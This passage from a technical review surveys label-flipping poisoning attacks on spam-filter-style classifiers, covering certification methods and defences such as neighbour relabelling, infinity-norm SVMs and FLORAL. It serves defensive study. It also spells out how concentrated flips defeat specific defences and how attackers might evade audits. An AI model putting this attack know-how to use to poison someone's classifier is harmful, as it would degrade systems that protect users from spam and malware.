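The amount of computation is the main obstacle, since the program gets harder to solve with every labelled example. Sabanayagam and colleagues used 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* puts the practical limit at 20 to 40 labels in total, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues put it at a few hundred training examples. Either limit is too low for a spam filter trained on 10,000 messages.

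*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) offers a certificate for much larger datasets and reports higher certified accuracy than the exact method in one test with 10% of the labels flipped. An exact certificate already gives the highest accuracy that can be certified for a given model, so the higher figure must come from a different classifier.

Exact certification is much faster if C is small enough for the earlier result from Mohgaonkar and colleagues to apply. Finding the smallest attack on a test example then takes little more than a sort, which runs in O(n log n) time for n training examples. On CIFAR-10, some predictions remained certified against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The method is also exact with ten classes.

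The same sorting method works for least squares at any strength of penalty, because the score is again a sum of labels multiplied by fixed coefficients. With a general kernel, calculating the coefficients requires a matrix with a row and column for every training example, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a single least-squares model only for 1s and 7s. A linear classifier can instead use a matrix with a row and column for every feature, which is much smaller if there are far fewer features than training examples. The owner of a least-squares spam filter could therefore find the exact number of flips needed to change the filter's decision on any given email. Gupta and colleagues' problem is much harder because it allows any linear classifier that fits the labels, however the victim trains.

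### Certificates for voting classifiers

Another way to limit the effect of flips is to split the training set into separate parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. The split must not depend on the labels, so that an attacker cannot influence it. Each flip then affects only one vote. If 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20 for spam, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes, which takes at least 30 flips.

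That count assumes that one flip is always enough to change a vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips each vote would take, then find the combination of votes that changes the result with the fewest flips. If every vote in the example took five flips, the attacker would need at least 150. Finding the combination takes time proportional to the square of the number of classifiers, which is manageable even for a thousand.

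Splitting the training data into fewer parts often gave stronger guarantees. With least-squares models on CIFAR-10, the median correct prediction withstood 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, it withstood 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any voting version. The vote of a model trained on little data is probably easier to change, which can outweigh the benefit of confining each flip to one vote.

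### One prediction or the whole test set

Most of these certificates consider each test example separately, so they let the attacker choose different flips for each one. Someone who poisons a spam filter has to choose one set of flips for all future mail. The share of test predictions that are both correct and certified is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy on that test set after any attack within the budget, and the true accuracy may be much higher.

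Sabanayagam and colleagues measured the difference by extending their program to find the single set of flips that changes the most test predictions. They tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, on a two-class set of research papers with 20 labelled examples. With a budget of 20%, or four flips, the separate certificates could not guarantee any prediction. But in every network they compared, any single set of four flips could change less than 60% of the predictions.

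For one standard network, the share of predictions that no attack could overturn was 86% with one flip, 56% with two and 47% with three. The share was the same with four flips as with five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets but could not fully explain them.

The joint calculation needs another yes-or-no variable for each test example, so it is even harder to scale. On the real datasets, Sabanayagam and colleagues used random samples of 50 test examples. A spam filter's owner could certify individual emails more easily by using least squares or a small C, but would get only a cautious estimate of how much an attacker could lower overall accuracy.

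## Defences against concentrated flips

Concentrated flips do harm only if they stay in the training set and outweigh the correct labels around them. A defender can try to limit the influence of any small group of examples, or to find and correct the flipped labels before training. Unlike certificates, the methods below guarantee nothing about a prediction. The evidence for them comes from experiments, nearly always with attackers who chose their flips without taking the defence into account.

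### Spreading influence over more examples

An SVM may depend on a small number of support vectors, which makes those examples good targets. In their 2011 paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a correction that shares the influence more widely. It assumes that each label flips independently with probability μ. The expected value of a label is then 1 − 2μ times the original, so the expected product of two different labels shrinks by the factor

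c = (1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ).

The product of a label with itself is always 1 and does not shrink. With these expected values, the SVM's dual problem becomes

minimise over α: (c/2) Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j) + ((1 − c)/2) Σ_i α_i² (x_i·x_i) − Σ_i α_i,

with the same constraints as before. A nonlinear SVM uses the kernel in place of the products x_i·x_j. The middle term is new. It penalises squared multipliers, so sharing influence among several examples costs less than giving it all to one. At μ = 10%, c is 0.64. At μ = 50%, c is zero, and if the classes are balanced and the messages equally long, every multiplier is the same, as under the mean-difference rule.

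Spreading influence across more training emails can increase the number of flips an attack needs. In the example with "prize" and "winner", cancelling the weight of "prize" took five flips against an ordinary SVM and 14 against the mean-difference rule, which uses every email to set the weights. This doesn't always help. In the set of 100 emails with word A, both methods fail at the thirteenth flip, and the mean-difference rule then makes more errors than the SVM.

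The correction's main weakness is that it assumes labels are flipped independently and with equal probability, and an attacker who concentrates on one word does not flip them that way. The defender also has to guess μ.

Demontis, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, pursue the same goal with a different penalty. Their classifier scores an example by Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b, where k is the kernel and each α_i can have either sign, and it solves

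minimise over α and b: max_i |α_i| + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)).

The penalty depends only on the largest α, so the others can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty. Many examples that would be reserve points in an ordinary SVM therefore gain some influence.

Demontis and colleagues justify this penalty with an earlier theorem that penalising the size of the weights is equivalent to training against the worst small changes to the features. If an attacker concentrates the changes on a few features, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues treat a few flipped labels as similarly concentrated noise. The theorem applies to flipped labels only by analogy, because flipping a label leaves the features and the kernel values unchanged.

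They first tested the method on 60 training examples with two features, 18 of which alfa-tilt flipped:

| Classifier | Test error, no flips | Test error, 18 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 3% | 60% |
| SVM with the 2011 correction | 5% | 48% |
| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% |

The least-squares SVM replaces the hinge loss with a squared loss and also gives every example some influence. The differences look large, but the test set had only 40 examples. The two best classifiers used C = 0.01 while the other two used C = 1, so stronger regularisation may explain part of the gap.

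The comparisons on real data are more convincing because they cover a range of C values. On six standard datasets, Demontis and colleagues found that the infinity-norm SVM was the most secure overall, although the best value of C varied. They also tested it on about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, using 736 features that count how often a file calls particular JavaScript functions. The infinity-norm SVM again had the highest accuracy under alfa-tilt. They present these results only as charts.

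The paper's attacker has perfect knowledge of the system. However, alfa-tilt chooses its flips using an ordinary SVM's multipliers, and the paper does not describe a version adapted to the infinity-norm penalty. An attack that accounted for the penalty might do more damage.

### Would even feature weights help?

A family of defences related to the infinity-norm SVM evens out the weights of features rather than the influence of training examples. This seems suited to stopping an attacker who looks for the largest weights. These defences come from work on evasion, where an attacker changes a malicious message after training so that the filter lets it through. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) explains that an attacker should have to change more features if no single one carries much weight.

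*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) measures evenness as

E = Σ_j |w_j| / (d · max_j |w_j|),

where d is the number of features. E is 1 if all the weights are the same size and 1/d if only one is non-zero. For the weights 0.190, −0.150 and 0.005 of "prize", "meeting" and "today", it is 0.61. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) penalised the largest weight in Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, and found that this improved security more than earlier ways of evening out the weights. The benefit depends on the attack. In *On Security and Sparsity*, an SVM with this penalty was the most secure when evaders changed a few features heavily, but an ordinary SVM did better when they made small changes to many.

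Spreading weight evenly across features probably gives little protection against flipped labels. In the example with "prize" and "winner", the SVM gives each word a weight of 2, so E is already 1, yet five flips still cancel the weight of "prize". The number of flips needed depends on the labels of the emails that contain the word, and a penalty on the weights does not change those labels.

Evening out the weights would make it harder for an attacker to pick out the most important features, because their weights would be similar. But the attacker could rank messages by their total score across all features, and a message with many spam words would still score higher than a message with one. More even weights could limit the damage if they made the filter use several words that occur in the same spam. In the example, after "prize" had lost its weight, the filter still used "winner" to catch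 the spam that contained both words. The evasion papers did not set out to test this, and Demontis and colleagues leave the trade-off between resisting poisoning and resisting evasion to future work.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Other defences look for the flipped labels. A confidently classified spam message usually resembles other spam, so if an attacker relabels it as legitimate, its label will differ from those of its neighbours. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* uses this difference to repair the training set. The method finds each example's k nearest neighbours and, if the share with the most common label is at least a threshold η, gives the example that label.

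When the paper's own greedy attack flipped 20% of a linear classifier's training labels, relabelling kept the error close to its clean level on breast cancer data and Spambase, and only slightly above it on handwritten 1s and 7s. With no attack, relabelling increased the error a little because it changed some correct labels. These tests used only 100 training examples at a time, with η at 0.5, and the defender chose k using another 100 examples that the attacker could not alter. The paper leaves attackers who try to avoid detection, or who coordinate their flips, to future work.

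Coordinated flips are a serious problem for this defence. Suppose that word A is the only feature in the set of 100 emails, where it occurs in 30 spam and 5 legitimate emails. The 35 emails with A then have identical features, so with k = 34 each has the other 34 as its neighbours. After ten of the spam emails are flipped to legitimate, each flipped email has 20 neighbours labelled as spam and 14 labelled as legitimate. Relabelling with η = 0.5 restores all ten, but it also relabels the five legitimate emails with A as spam. The repair works for up to 11 flips.

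After 14 flips, 19 of the emails with A are labelled legitimate and 16 are labelled spam. The defence now keeps the flipped labels and relabels the remaining 16 spam emails as legitimate, which completes the attack. Raising η to 0.7 would prevent this, but the defence could then repair at most six flips.

In this example, relabelling helps the SVM with C = 0.1, which would otherwise fail after eight flips, but not the SVM with C = 10, which withstands 12 flips without it.

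A real filter compares messages by all their words, so flipped messages that share one word may fall in different neighbourhoods. If the attacker relabels a prize scam, a lottery advert and a fake survey that all contain "prize", each one's label will probably differ from its neighbours' labels. But if the attacker relabels an entire campaign of near-identical messages, the flipped labels become the local majority. Ranking by weight makes this more likely, because identical messages have identical scores and the attack tends to flip them together.

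The choice of distance also affects which messages count as neighbours. For word-presence features, the squared Euclidean distance between two messages is the number of words that appear in only one of them. Two messages of 100 distinct words with 10 in common have a squared distance of 180. A message of 10 distinct words that shares 5 with one of them is closer to it, at 100. Short messages may therefore become neighbours of much longer, largely unrelated ones.

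*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Weerasinghe and colleagues, describes a defence that reduces the influence of suspicious examples instead of changing their labels. For each example, the method measures how densely neighbours with the same label surround it, and does the same for neighbours with the opposite label. It compares the ratio of the two measurements with typical values for flipped and unflipped examples, then gives the example a weight β between 0.1 and 1. The SVM caps the example's multiplier at Cβ instead of C, which limits the most suspicious examples to a tenth of the usual maximum influence.

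The defender needs examples of flipped labels, perhaps from a simulated attack, to learn the typical values. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested flips chosen by alfa, alfa-tilt, farfirst and other attacks, and reported that the defence lowered error rates by about 10% on average. These attackers know the SVM's settings and training data, but they choose their flips as if the SVM weighted all the examples equally.

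### Flips that do more harm are easier to find

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026) compares several ways to audit training labels. One measures the share of an example's neighbours that carry a different label. Another, the prototype audit, compares each example with the average of each class and flags it if it resembles another class more than its own.

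For two classes, the prototype audit is closely related to weight ranking. Apart from rescaling, its suspicion score is the negative of the example's margin under the mean-difference rule. When weight ranking uses every feature, it flips the messages with the highest margins, and flipping a label turns a high margin into a low one. The audit therefore ranks the flips that lower the weights most as the most suspicious.

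This holds only while the flips have not reversed the weights. In the 1,000-message training set, 50 flips of spam containing "prize" reduce its weight from 0.190 to 0.090. The word still indicates spam, so it is still evidence against the flipped labels. After 95 flips, the weight is zero and the word gives no evidence about the label. With more flips, the audit begins to flag the spam messages whose labels are correct. Dey and Islam recompute each class average after dropping the 20% of examples furthest from it, which may delay this failure.

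Their experiments concern neural networks and a different goal. They use the backdoor attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, which flipped 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. A network trained on these labels classified 99.7% of truck images as deer when the images carried a hidden pattern. The results are still useful for designing an audit because they separate the choice of test from the choice of features.

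The choice of features mattered more. Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour test with three sets of features on an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, and measured the chance that the test ranked a random flipped example above a random unflipped one. With features from the network trained on the flipped labels, this was 55%, barely better than guessing, because the network had learned to make the flipped images look normal. It was 97% with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and 99.5% with features from a network trained on correct labels. A spam filter's weights and margins have the same problem, but its raw word counts don't, because they don't depend on the labels.

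A better ranking did not always produce a safer model. Dey and Islam deleted the same number of examples with each method, retrained the network and measured how often the dog-to-cat backdoor still worked. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, ranked the flips slightly better than the prototype audit by the measure above, but it left the backdoor working 67% of the time, compared with 26% for the prototype audit. The measure covers the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top-ranked examples. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging an audit by retraining the model.

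They also tested an attacker who knew about the audit, which most other work on defences does not. When the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test was also much harder to evade directly, since only 5 flips could stay below its threshold, compared with 579 for the prototype audit. But switching to an audit that the attacker had not targeted did not clearly improve the retrained model. Although one audit caught 45% of the flips and the other 28%, the resulting backdoor success rates differed by only about two percentage points.

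Before any attack, a defender can estimate how many flips could be hidden. Dey and Islam count the examples of one class that could take another class's label and still agree with at least half of their neighbours. The count was zero for trucks relabelled as deer, and deleting the most suspicious examples in that case cut the backdoor's success from 99.7% to 0.2%. For the three other pairs of classes they tested, the count was between 72 and 265, and about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

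The count requires trusted labels. It also considers one flip at a time, so it underestimates the danger from concentrated flips, which can protect one another by supplying neighbours with matching labels. The training results include only one pair with a count of zero, so the pattern needs more evidence. A spam filter's owner could do the same calculation by counting the spam messages whose neighbours are mostly legitimate.

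### Training against a simulated attacker

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach propose FLORAL in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*. It trains an SVM against an attacker who flips labels throughout training. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the examples with the largest multipliers.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of them.
3. Adjust all the multipliers slightly to fit the altered labels.

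The next round starts from the original labels again, with the new multipliers. The procedure makes the SVM less dependent on any particular label. It can also undo a real attack, because flipped labels often have large multipliers and the simulated attacker may flip them back. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, 25–35% of the flipped labels were flipped back. Correct labels that conflict with the attack can also have large multipliers, so the simulated attacker sometimes flips those too.

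Bal and colleagues prove that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close to one and the steps are small enough. They do not show that the resulting classifier is accurate.

Their experiments provide a rare comparison of several defences under the same attacks. The first dataset, called Moon, consists of two interlocking crescents, and the attacker flips the examples furthest from the boundary of a linear classifier. The second consists of handwritten 1s and 7s, with flips chosen by alfa-tilt. These are the accuracies at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

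| Dataset and labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | 2011 correction | Neighbour relabelling | Neighbour-based weights | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents, none | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Crescents, 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Crescents, 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Crescents, 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 76.8% |
| Digits, none | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
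| Digits, 10% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Digits, 25% | 71.3% | 70.1% | 52.6% | 70.5% | 78.8% |

FLORAL did best or tied for best in every row with flipped labels, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean data. The 2011 correction lowered accuracy on clean crescents by almost three percentage points and rarely helped under attack, even though the experimenters set μ using the true flip rate. Relabelling helped slightly on the digits at a 10% flip rate but did much worse than no defence at 25%. That would happen if the flipped labels had become the majority in many neighbourhoods.

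The comparison somewhat favours FLORAL. For the crescents, Bal and colleagues tried several sizes of simulated attack and reported the best. They also set the threshold for neighbour relabelling between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the flip rate, whereas its inventors used 0.5 and found the defence less effective at higher thresholds. This method appears in the results as LS-SVM, a name that usually means the least-squares SVM. All the SVMs used RBF kernels, so the table doesn't show how the defences would rank on a linear classifier.

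The paper argues that flips far from the boundary are easy to recognise, but every defence in its table scored below 77% when the labels of the furthest 25% of points in the crescents data were flipped.

FLORAL was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary SVM on film reviews when both used features from the language model RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL was 86.4% accurate and the ordinary SVM 85.8%. RoBERTa trained directly on the flipped labels reached 77.2%, so most of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa came from using an SVM on RoBERTa's features.

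FLORAL's simulated attacker has access to the model, but none of the real attacks in these tests used flips chosen to defeat FLORAL. The paper acknowledges that the defence may work less well against other attacks. An attacker who knew the training procedure could look for flips that influence the model without receiving the largest multipliers, because the simulated attacker is likely to reverse flips that do.

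### Checks a model owner can make

Simpler precautions may also catch concentrated flips, although most are untested against weight-ranked attacks. One is to compare the classifier before and after retraining. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an earlier method for distributed SVMs that rejects an update if new data change the weights and multipliers too much. The method must start from clean data, because otherwise it would protect a model that is already poisoned. It also cannot work with an RBF kernel, which has no explicit weights to compare.

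An owner who compares only the weights can miss an attack, since the weight of A in the one-word SVM with C = 10 doesn't change until the filter fails. The multipliers would give an earlier warning, and so would the share of emails with A whose labels differ from the filter's predictions. That share rises from 5 in 35 to 17 in 35 over the first 12 flips and is easy to calculate for any classifier.

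The owner can also use the attacker's ranking to decide which labels to check by hand. After 50 flips of spam containing "prize" in the 1,000-message set, 60 messages with that word are labelled legitimate, 50 of them wrongly. Someone who read three of the 60 at random would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one flip, compared with about 14% for three messages drawn from the whole training set. This assumes that the reader recognises spam on sight. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that people can spot wrong labels on images but not in more abstract data, such as records of network traffic. An attacker who expected the check could choose less important words, but the flips would then do less damage.

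A small set of trusted labels lets the owner measure the model's error without interference from the attacker. The tests of neighbour relabelling used such a set to choose k, but not to detect bad models. Checking the error on this set would catch a bad model before release, but it might give no earlier warning, since the error can stay constant until the last flip.

Another approach is to measure how each training example affects accuracy and discard the harmful ones. *Label Sanitization* reports that this works in some cases but becomes too slow on large datasets. It can also fail on concentrated flips, because removing one of 13 flips may restore the SVM while removing one of 14 changes nothing. Testing all the labels from one account together would require fewer retraining runs and show their combined effect. This is untested here, and an attacker could defeat it by spreading the flips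 over many accounts.

Limiting the number of labels from each account would force the attacker to spread the flips across several accounts. Cancelling the weight of "prize" in the 1,000-message set takes 95 flips, so with a limit of ten labels per account, the attacker would need at least ten accounts. The easier it is to open new accounts, the less this limit protects the classifier, and the experiments above do not test such limits. A strict limit would also discard many honest labels in a system like the early Gmail filter, where a small number of users did most of the reporting.
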